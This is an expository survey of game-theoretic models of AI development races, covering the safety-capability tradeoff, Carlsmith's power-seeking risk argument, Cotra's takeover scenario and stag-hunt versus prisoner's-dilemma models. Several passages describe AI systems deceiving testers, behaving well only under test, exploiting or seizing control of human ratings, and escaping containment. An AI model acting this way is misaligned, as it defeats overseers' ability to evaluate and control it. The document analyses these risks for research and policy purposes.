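*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) uses the third form of the tradeoff, in which safety takes time. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and below level 3 it has a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but a version below the state's own level is less likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it better. At level 3, deployment is perfectly safe. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1.

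A state with no rival would simply wait for level 3. With a rival, it may lose while it waits. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the leader is at level 2 while the laggard is at level 1. What the states do depends on the risk of disaster each time one of them deploys the most powerful version it has:

- Above about 20%, neither deploys at first. If the laggard catches up at level 2, both deploy the weaker, safer version.
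- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Now suppose that safety research cuts this risk from 21% to 16%. If we work through the model's rules, the overall risk of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues count the safest one, so this is the outcome for states that coordinate as well as they can. (With only three knowledge levels, behaviour changes abruptly. Finer steps would probably make the change smoother.)

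Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can lower the risk in some cases and raise it in others. If enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, so making those safer reduces the risk. In cases where safety research could raise the risk, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could wait to share a safety technique until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

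The laggard's position matters because at level 1 it has no safe version to fall back on, whereas at level 2 it could deploy something equally capable at much lower risk. Consider a laggard that will certainly lose unless it acts now. Let f be the chance that deploying settles the race, by victory or by disaster, and let δ be the chance of disaster. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, losing the race counts as a loss of e, the laggard's enmity. Waiting therefore means a loss of e. Deploying means an average loss of δ from disasters, plus (1 − f)e from the cases where the attempt fails and the laggard loses anyway. Deploying is better if e × f is greater than δ. At f = 0.5, a laggard with enmity of 0.3 accepts a risk of up to 15%, and one with enmity of 0.6 accepts up to 30%. If its technology is so poor that f is close to zero, it doesn't deploy.

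In a model by Stafford and colleagues, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the risk falls if the laggard catches up. When enmity is low or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up can make the race more dangerous. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. Other countries could in principle help the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may be more effective.

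### Safety work that improves the product, and safety work that doesn't

For some kinds of safety work, θ may well be zero or negative. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This makes a model more reliable and better at following instructions. If a model misreads one request in 20, a customer who makes 100 requests a day will encounter about five errors daily, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Jensen and colleagues also mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

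Developers can use a gain in safety to move faster. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback may have made some labs comfortable releasing models that are more capable and so perhaps more dangerous.

Tests for rare catastrophic behaviour are a harder case. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer needs about three million clean trials to be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. A customer who gives the model 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of seeing the behaviour. If the trials find nothing, the developer ends up with the same product, but later. Knowing that the product is safe may have a real benefit, but most of it goes to the people a disaster would have harmed.

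Redwood Research propose measuring how much such work slows a developer, compared with how fast it would move if it ignored the risk from its own AI. They mention a safety measure equivalent to a 20% slowdown of all the developer's computing power and labour, but the figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Jensen and colleagues likewise try many values of θ without estimating it for any company. The size of the tradeoff is therefore an input to these models, so their results can't be evidence for it.

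Measuring the average delay from safety work would not settle the matter either. A company's safety programme could cause no delay overall, because better instruction following makes up for the time spent on everything else. Another month of tests for rare behaviour would still be pure delay, so a company in a race has reason to skip it.

### Is the tradeoff an illusion?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, challenges the tradeoff at the national level. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. Its supporters promise that deregulation speeds up innovation, but Abiri replies that "the opposite is quite often true". Companies report that well-designed governance frameworks streamline their work, investment flows towards regulated markets, and clear rules reduce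 uncertainty. In Abiri's view, environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry.

As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation comes from environmental policy. Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that partly, fully or even more than fully offset the cost of complying. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded from a 2017 review that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is decent evidence that regulation need not cripple an industry, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because regulators can measure exhaust emissions far more easily than the risk of a one-in-a-million failure.

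The best reply to the claim that the tradeoff is an illusion starts from the point in *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* that for almost any AI agent that achieves a goal safely, another achieves more of it unsafely. Dropping a safety requirement gives a developer more designs to choose from, and the best of these can't be worse at the task than the best safe design. A safety rule can still speed up a developer by leading them to a good safe design they had overlooked. Once they have found it, though, further safety reduces performance. The reply doesn't show by how much, and for some products the loss may be tiny.

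Abiri's claim is also about regulation, which differs from safety work, and it depends heavily on the regulation being "well-designed". Redwood Research point out that a company under pressure from regulators or the public will choose measures that satisfy them, and these may not be the ones that reduce risk most for their cost. A rule can therefore slow a company down without making its systems much safer.

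Part of that argument even depends on a tradeoff between safety and speed. Abiri warns that competition to build artificial general intelligence creates powerful incentives that undermine safety, and it could hardly do so if safety didn't slow development.

Abiri has a better argument against deregulation, which works even if safety slows development. Like Arbel and Tokson, Abiri argues that rivals soon catch up, so there is little to gain from speed. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

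## The argument that misaligned systems will be deployed anyway

Race models explain why a developer might give up some safety to get ahead. It is less obvious why anyone would deploy a system that might try to take power from its own developer.

The most detailed answer is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy. Carlsmith calls such a system misaligned if, once deployed, it would meet situations in which it seeks power in ways nobody intended. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows these probabilities multiplied together.

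| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
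| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's third premise is about the temptation to deploy misaligned systems, and his fourth is about what happens when developers deploy them, so no premise covers deployment alone. He puts the probability that the third and fourth premises are both true at 26%, given the first two.

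In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but he didn't say which premises had become more likely. By November 2025 he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, again without giving a new figure for deployment.

### Why people don't fly in planes that crash

Carlsmith begins his section on deployment with the objection that people won't use systems they can't make safe. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't fly, rather than constantly dying in crashes. A cleaning robot that sometimes killed the cat would be hard to sell. Safety failures are also expensive for companies. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost it an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. And anyone who builds something that could kill everybody has a personal reason not to deploy it.

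He accepts most of this, and doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that is obviously failing to do what they want. He worries about a system that looks like a good product to its developer, because it is useful and behaves well in every test, but that would seek power in some situation the tests didn't cover.

Whether a developer deploys a misaligned system depends partly on what the developer believes about it. Carlsmith assumes that the system is misaligned and asks how the developer might fail to notice. The developer may not have looked hard enough, may lack good tests, may have little experience of earlier failures, or may reason badly. Real use may differ from the test conditions, and the system may deceive its testers.

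The decision also depends on what the developer hopes to gain. Carlsmith lists these benefits:

- profit
- power for the decision-makers, their company or their country
- progress on social problems, such as curing diseases
- prestige
- the thrill and momentum of scientific discovery
- keeping up with a competitor
- preventing someone else from deploying a comparable system first

Only the last two require a rival, although power and prestige are often worth more when others compete for them. A developer can also get some of the benefits from a misaligned system, for instance by making money from it until it causes harm.

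Despite these benefits, decision-makers have reasons not to deploy a misaligned system, including poor sales of an unreliable product, legal and reputational harm, danger to themselves and their families, and concern for everyone else.

A hypothetical company would earn 10 by deploying a system. If the system is misaligned, it will do 1,000 in damage, including 50 to the company. The true chance of misalignment is 30%.

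| What the company counts | It deploys if it puts the chance of misalignment below |
|---|---|
| All the damage | 1% |
| Only its own share of the damage | 20% |
| Its own share, plus 8 in sales lost to a rival if it waits | 36% |

In this example, a company that knows the true risk and cares only about itself deploys only if it has a rival. But a company with no rival would also deploy if it mistakenly put the risk at 15%. Even before competition is considered, ignoring the damage to other people raises the acceptable risk from 1% to 20%. With other numbers, competition could matter much more or much less, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much it contributes.

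### What is left without competition

If one company built all advanced AI and no other could enter the market, it would have more time for testing, so it would probably make fewer mistakes about its systems. It could still make some, because nobody can test a system in every situation it will encounter, particularly if the world is changing quickly and the system keeps learning after deployment.

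Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a story about chimpanzees. Scientists breed chimps that are much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimps could design vaccines, cure cancer, win elections and plan military campaigns, but they don't care about people and would seize power if that got them more food. Carlsmith expects people would find it increasingly hard not to use them. Some of his reasons involve rivals. For example, a candidate who refused the chimps' help would lose to one who accepted it. But even a world government with no competitors would want the vaccine in a pandemic.

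Deception doesn't require a competing developer either. A system with long-term goals may have more influence after deployment than before, which gives it a reason to behave well in tests whatever its goals are. Carlsmith mentions a crude early version of this problem, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted those that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria varied the test so that they couldn't recognise it, they evolved to stop replicating at random some of the time, and some still passed. A developer that faced no time pressure could run more tests of this kind, but a more capable system might also be better at passing them.

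Harm to outsiders also remains a problem. Carlsmith compares it to climate change, where the people who emit carbon suffer little of the harm. He notes that AI differs in an important way, because a severe disaster could quickly kill the people who caused it. That should make them more careful than a power company is about its emissions. But each deployment may add only a little to the danger, and people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory and even scientific discovery.

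Small risks add up. If each deployment has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand independent deployments have a 63% chance of causing at least one. This is true whether one company makes all of them or a thousand companies make one each.

The number of developers also matters for a reason that doesn't depend on the competition premise, though it is easy to confuse with rivalry. Some developers will be overconfident or careless. If each of ten developers has a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system and deploying it, the chance that at least one does so is 65%, even if none of them is trying to beat the others. The chance is lower if they tend to make the same mistakes. Merging the ten into one would therefore reduce the risk even if competition had never led anyone to cut back on safety.

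A system could also escape without anyone deciding to deploy it. Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment and leaves it outside his six premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI names it as the main additional route to disaster. It can happen without an attractive product or a customer, though a laboratory in a hurry might have weaker containment.

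### How much Carlsmith relies on rivalry

Carlsmith expects competition to make things worse. As in the race models, he assumes that greater safety means slower development, so a developer with an insecure lead may take more risk and push its rivals to do the same. In a bad case, everyone must accept more danger or leave the race. This is close to the no-choice claim, but Carlsmith says only that it could happen.

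He then cautions that competition does not always produce a general race to the bottom on safety. There is none among drug companies, for example, even though they compete and it pays to be first with a new drug. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the "bottom" far enough, and he contrasts game-theoretical models with "the concrete mess of social and political reality". He says that how competition will affect a particular kind of AI is a further question.

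Carlsmith therefore does examine the competition premise, but he leaves a gap in his argument by not investigating whether AI is more like pharmaceuticals or more like climate change. There are reasons to doubt that AI companies will turn out like drug companies by default. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug, and a drug doesn't behave better because it is in a trial. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that it should be illegal to proceed with dangerous AI development unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards. He describes this as vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

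His reasons for the individual probabilities also show where competition matters. For the 40% premise, about misaligned systems that look attractive, he is mainly unsure how hard alignment will be and how often a bad system will look good. He mentions competition last, together with harm to others and differences in how careful developers are. Competition has a larger role in the 65% premise, about actual damage, because he expects the least responsible developers to use risky systems first and others to feel pressure to follow "or get left behind". But he also expects smaller failures to give a warning and people to try hard to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

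Carlsmith gives no figures for a world without rivals. If the absence of rivals reduced both of these probabilities by a quarter, his original total would fall from 5.1% to 2.9%. Rivalry could also affect the next premise, because people using safer but less capable systems to stop misaligned ones would be at a disadvantage.

### Cotra's assumption that companies race forward

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made a more specific argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She considers a system trained on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. The people who rate its work sometimes make mistakes, so a system that learns to exploit those mistakes can earn higher ratings than an honest one. If it became powerful enough, it might earn even higher ratings by taking control of the rating process.

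Cotra assumes that companies will "race forward", meaning they will train the most powerful systems they can and won't pause before those systems could defeat humanity. She also assumes that the training method will keep working as systems grow, and that companies will work on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

Despite its name, the racing assumption describes what companies do without specifying why. Rivalry is an obvious reason, but a company with no rivals could behave the same way if it wanted to cure cancer or didn't believe the warnings. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on nobody stopping and only indirectly on competition. The scenario would not begin if companies paused in time, whether because of a treaty, a law or their own fear. The forecast is conditional on a lack of countermeasures, as the title indicates.

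The companion argument *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* shows more clearly that rivalry plays a limited role. It holds that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, even if people build and deploy them with good intentions.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rely even less on rivalry to explain why the technology is dangerous. They think loss of control is the default result of building superhuman AI, even for a monopolist with no reason to hurry, and that it would threaten humanity's survival.

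Yudkowsky and Soares use rivalry differently, to help explain why companies keep building something that their own leaders say could cause extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes those companies as being in a "high-stakes race to the bottom". But Yudkowsky and Soares propose unprecedented collective action, which would be pointless if the fixed-structure claim were true. If they are right about the danger, reducing competition without stopping development would mostly postpone the disaster.

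Carlsmith also gives a shorter version of his argument, in which he assigns a probability of 35% to the premise about misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy, and 20% to the premise that deployed systems then cause an existential catastrophe. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares puts both at 95%. Most of his hope is that the systems will take longer to arrive than he expects. The two disagree about how hard alignment is and how easily a misaligned system could take over, so better evidence about competition would do little to settle the disagreement.

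### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

A developer may accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still build it, arguing that someone else would anyway. Carlsmith now thinks that every viable justification for trying to build superintelligence appeals to this possibility. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a 2025 post about his move to an AI developer, he writes that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk by themselves.

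He adds that the argument has bad versions, such as that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action". The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar point in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He listed "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among developers' reasons, alongside wanting a great deal of money and, in some cases, wanting to usher in a new species. Mixed motives don't make the argument wrong. Its strength depends on four premises: that a rival exists, would build the system at about the same time, would be no safer, and would not respond to restraint.

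The existence of a rival looks like the easiest premise to defend. Several companies are already competing, and Carlsmith's 2021 report predicts that more will become able to build such systems unless someone prevents it. He also thinks some competitors would go ahead whatever anyone else did. The best reply is that rivals need enormous numbers of chips. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that the race would be much slower if nobody in the world could get those chips or the energy to run them. There are also precedents for restraint. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have, and countries have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons. So a company can safely assume that it has rivals today, but governments that together controlled the chip supply could not treat those rivals as inevitable.

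Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge leaks and rivals soon catch up. But a company that is six months ahead can spend almost six months on safety and still finish first, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A rival six months behind is therefore not a reason to deploy today. This reply is weaker when everyone is racing to gain a lead, because nobody may have much of one.

The premise about safety can mean that the rival would be exactly as safe or that it would be less safe. If the rival would be exactly as safe, holding back makes little difference to the danger, so the argument at most excuses going ahead. It shows that a developer *should* go ahead only if the rival would be less safe. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's version, in which a safety-conscious company builds the most powerful AI first and so sets the norms for the industry. One point in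 favour of this version is that such a company can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models and publish what it finds. Carlsmith thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he now works there and says he is less sure than he would like to be.

But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and at least some of them must be wrong. A new careful company also adds to the competition. Bau points out that Google had the motto "don't be evil" and that such mottos tend to lose their meaning as companies grow and compete, but thinks we should hold idealists to their ideals instead of becoming cynical. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the difference between a careful company and a careless one is too small to matter.

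The premise that a rival wouldn't slow down if you did is easy to overlook. In his later essay, Carlsmith imagines two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the other does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. If you are certain that the other country will rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if there is a chance q that it would slow down if yours did, the extinction risk from holding back is 10% × q + 60% × (1 − q), which is below 50% whenever q is more than 20%. If the other country were much more reckless, with a 90% risk, q would have to be more than 50%.

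(This leaves out any preference about who wins, which would raise the required q. It also assumes that your country's rush doesn't lead the other to rush and add a risk of its own, which would lower it.)

The strongest evidence for the premise is that some competitors don't believe in the danger and so have no reason to slow down. As evidence against it, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. But that is one person's statement of intent at one company, and it is easy to make. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* includes a criticism of Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country responds to another's defensive measures because it sees them as aggression. A rival that speeds up when it feels threatened does react to what others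 do, but it wouldn't necessarily slow down when they do, since it might prefer to take the lead.

All four premises have to be true of the same rival, but the argument often doesn't specify which rival it means. In summarizing the argument, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that "they" could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. An American company's domestic competitors may be only weeks behind, but they aren't obviously less safe, and one American law could restrain them all. That law wouldn't restrain a Chinese company, but a Chinese company may be further behind. Showing that one rival is close behind and another is reckless doesn't establish the argument for either.

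The strength of the argument also depends on who is making it. A single company can't stop the others, so it may reasonably take their plans as given. A legislature can stop every company in its country, and several governments together could do more. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence at present, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally. Slowing everyone down might be extremely hard, but Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that it isn't obviously much harder than the alternative of building machines that could take over the world, and making them acceptably safe, before anyone else builds dangerous ones.

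Some people would refuse to build such a system even if they thought all four premises were true. Carlsmith's possible reasons for dropping out of the race include the view that destroying humanity yourself is unacceptable even if someone else will do it anyway. A developer who holds that view does not need to predict what its rivals will do.

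## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway often add that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The economist James Miller made this argument in his book *Singularity Rising*, in a passage he later posted in the LessWrong thread *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He wrote that rival nations might see the danger and badly want an agreement, but find that the logic of the prisoner's dilemma defeats every attempt. More recently, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026) at the American research organisation RAND, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up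 sabotaging each other.

Other writers think the race is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. An agreement is more likely to work in a stag hunt, because neither side wants to break it.

### Four payoffs in two orders

In both games, two players each choose whether to hold back or race. Game theorists name a player's four possible payoffs as follows:

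| Payoff | You | Your rival |
|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | race | holds back |
| R (reward) | hold back | holds back |
| P (punishment) | race | races |
| S (sucker's payoff) | hold back | races |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, while in a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. (The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.) If your rival holds back, you prefer to race in a prisoner's dilemma (T > R) but to hold back in a stag hunt (R > T). If your rival races, you prefer to race in both games (P > S).

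The two firms deciding whether to skip a month of testing are in a prisoner's dilemma if they pay no damages. If each firm that skips pays damages of 3, and a firm that tests alone is ruined, the game becomes a stag hunt, because the payoff for skipping while the other firm tests (T) falls from 8 to 5, while the payoff when both test (R) stays at 6.

A prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, in which both sides race, while a stag hunt also has a second, in which both hold back. A commenter on *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point* suggests that some people who call AI development a prisoner's dilemma may mean only that your best choice depends on what others do. That is true of a stag hunt but not of a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is your best choice whatever others do.

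### How likely a disaster has to be

Katja Grace argued against the arms-race comparison before most of the formal models appeared. In a 2023 essay for Time, she compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints may get there first, but may also break the ice under everyone, including themselves, so even a selfish person might do best to walk.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) maintains that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly", but accepts as a fair objection that AI companies are racing and say so. The companies' behaviour is evidence of what they think the payoffs are, and they could be wrong.

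Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a similar argument about countries. People who argue that the United States should race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, a race would increase the risks of great-power war, losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

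In the August 2026 post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the LessWrong user Ikaxas, who teaches philosophy, credits Grace with the point and turns it into a small model. In the model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence.

- If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0.
- If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W.
- If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters.
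- The first system escapes control with probability q, which costs both sides D.

The four payoffs are then:

T = (1 − q)W − qD

R = 0

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD

(P contains no W because each side is as likely to gain it as to lose it.) Building against a rival that holds back is worth more than 0 only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below W/(W + D) and a stag hunt when q is above it. If W is 10 and D is 90, the crossover is at 10%, and the payoffs on either side of it look like this:

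| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only you build (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only your rival builds (S) | −14 | −26 |

Ikaxas was responding in part to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the model, the crossover is 50% only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

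Above the crossover, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a cautious government might still refuse to rely on it. At q = 20%, holding back leaves a government 10 better off than building if its rival also holds back, and 8 worse off if its rival builds. Holding back is the better choice only if the government thinks its rival is more than 44% likely (8/18) to do the same. At q = 11%, just above the crossover, it would need to be 90% sure.

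One of Ash's worries is that the loser would be helpless. Ikaxas correctly points out that making defeat worse never turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because you can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But a worse defeat does make it harder to trust your rival. If the loss from defeat is 50 instead of 10, the confidence you need that your rival will hold back rises from 44% to 71% at q = 20%. So Ash has good reason to find restraint frightening, though he is wrong that it requires such a high chance of doom.

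### When one side is ahead

In Ikaxas's model the two sides are equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a moratorium on superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state can pause, which makes its system as safe as possible, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing costs speed, but a frontrunner with a big enough lead may pause and still win. Depending on the size of the lead and the cost of a catastrophe, there are four possibilities:

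- Both states pause, because a catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
- Both race, because each fears its rival's advantage more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- The game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust.
- The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The last possibility is a problem for anyone who expects a responsible leader to set an example, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to win. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner gains less, or if nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence.

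Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but they don't claim that it already is, and they write that the room for one currently appears limited. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the same work by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether the conditions are met today is a separate question.

Their evidence that the conditions are getting closer to being met is fairly weak. They argue that people increasingly see losing control of AI as costly, and cite open letters from researchers and public polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on how much governments fear a catastrophe compared with how much they want to win, and polls are only indirect evidence of that. The 15% risk is also a loose inference from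 surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

### When the rival creates the risk anyway

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. In his model, a large enough disaster does not deter two rational players from deploying AGI, even if both expect to lose from it.

The first player to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and π the chance that the system is aligned. A misaligned system costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

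Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player deploys if leading is better than following. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out, and deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose π is 80%, V is 20, I is 8 and D is 90. The leader expects −10 and the follower −18, so each would rather lead. If the disaster were ten times worse, they would expect −172 and −180, so leading would still be better by 8.

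Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. In the example with D at 90, it runs from 10 to 32.5. With D at 900, it runs from 10 to 235, so a worse disaster widens the region without making players more careful.

The same cancellation occurs in Ikaxas's model. If your rival is building, you face the expected loss qD whether you build or not, and you gain (1 − q)W by building too. The two models differ when your rival isn't building. In Ikaxas's model, holding back can then mean that nobody builds and there is no risk. Tan's follower never gets that outcome, because its payoff assumes that the leader has already deployed. In the example, both players would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than −10 or −18.

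Abraham, Kavner and Moon find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their players can still choose whether to start a race, whereas his are already in one, and the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He also contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive. If we put the example's numbers into his nuclear formula, a player attacks only when the prize exceeds 32.5, and that threshold rises with D.

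The cancellation is correct, but it can't show that restraint is impossible, because it assumes that the rival will deploy. The best defence of that assumption comes from the older economic models of preemption that Tan builds on. If you know that your rival will deploy in June, you may want to deploy in May, and a rival who foresees this will aim for April. This reasoning is strong if both players are sure that somebody will deploy while the technology is still dangerous. If they instead expect an agreement to last until the technology is safe, there is no June deployment to pre-empt. Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so we can't use them to judge which expectation is reasonable.

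There is also a case between the two models, in which your rival creates a risk and you would add to it. In the comments on the post, Ikaxas considers what happens if the loser's misaligned AI can cause a disaster too. Suppose that W is 10, D is 90, and each side's system has an independent 20% chance of causing one. If both build, the risk is 36%, and each expects −32.4. A side that holds back while its rival builds expects −26. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma at all. (Game theorists call this a Harmony game.)

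On these numbers, if a rival builds, it is better to hold back when your own system would add more than about nine percentage points to the risk. In Tan's model, it adds no risk. Which case is more realistic depends on the technology. A second developer adds little danger if the first superintelligence can prevent all later ones, but each new system may add a lot if several powerful systems will exist side by side and any of them could escape.

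### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh start from Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to pace the frontier, and ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without government intervention. Their basic model has two firms, each of which can see what the other is doing.

A firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. While the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold, but in the simplest case λ is constant.

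A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own development and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold. If they pace jointly, both develop at speed g and stay exactly on it. Compared with a race, each firm loses (1 − g)α of profit growth because it is slower itself, but regains (1 − g)β because its rival is slower too. It also avoids the hazard. Joint pacing is therefore worth more than joint racing if:

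λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If α is 30% a year, β is 20% a year and g is 0.5, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both pace, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing if the hazard is above 5% a year. With a hazard of 8% a year and a discount rate of 15%, joint pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit to each firm, and joint racing about 7.7 times.

The formula compares the values of two outcomes, but firms don't necessarily reach the better one. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing becomes an equilibrium at this same level of hazard, but racing remains one until the hazard is higher, because a firm can't slow its rival by slowing down itself. Suppose a firm at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to speed g for a while, it avoids the hazard and loses (1 − g)α of profit growth, but it doesn't get the (1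 − g)β back. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 15% a year in the example.

| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 5% to 15% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 15% a year |

(The table covers strategies that depend only on where the firms and the threshold are now, and not on how they got there.)

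The middle region is much like a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced. The leader therefore risks little to find out whether its rival will cooperate, but a firm that is certain its rival won't has no reason to slow down.

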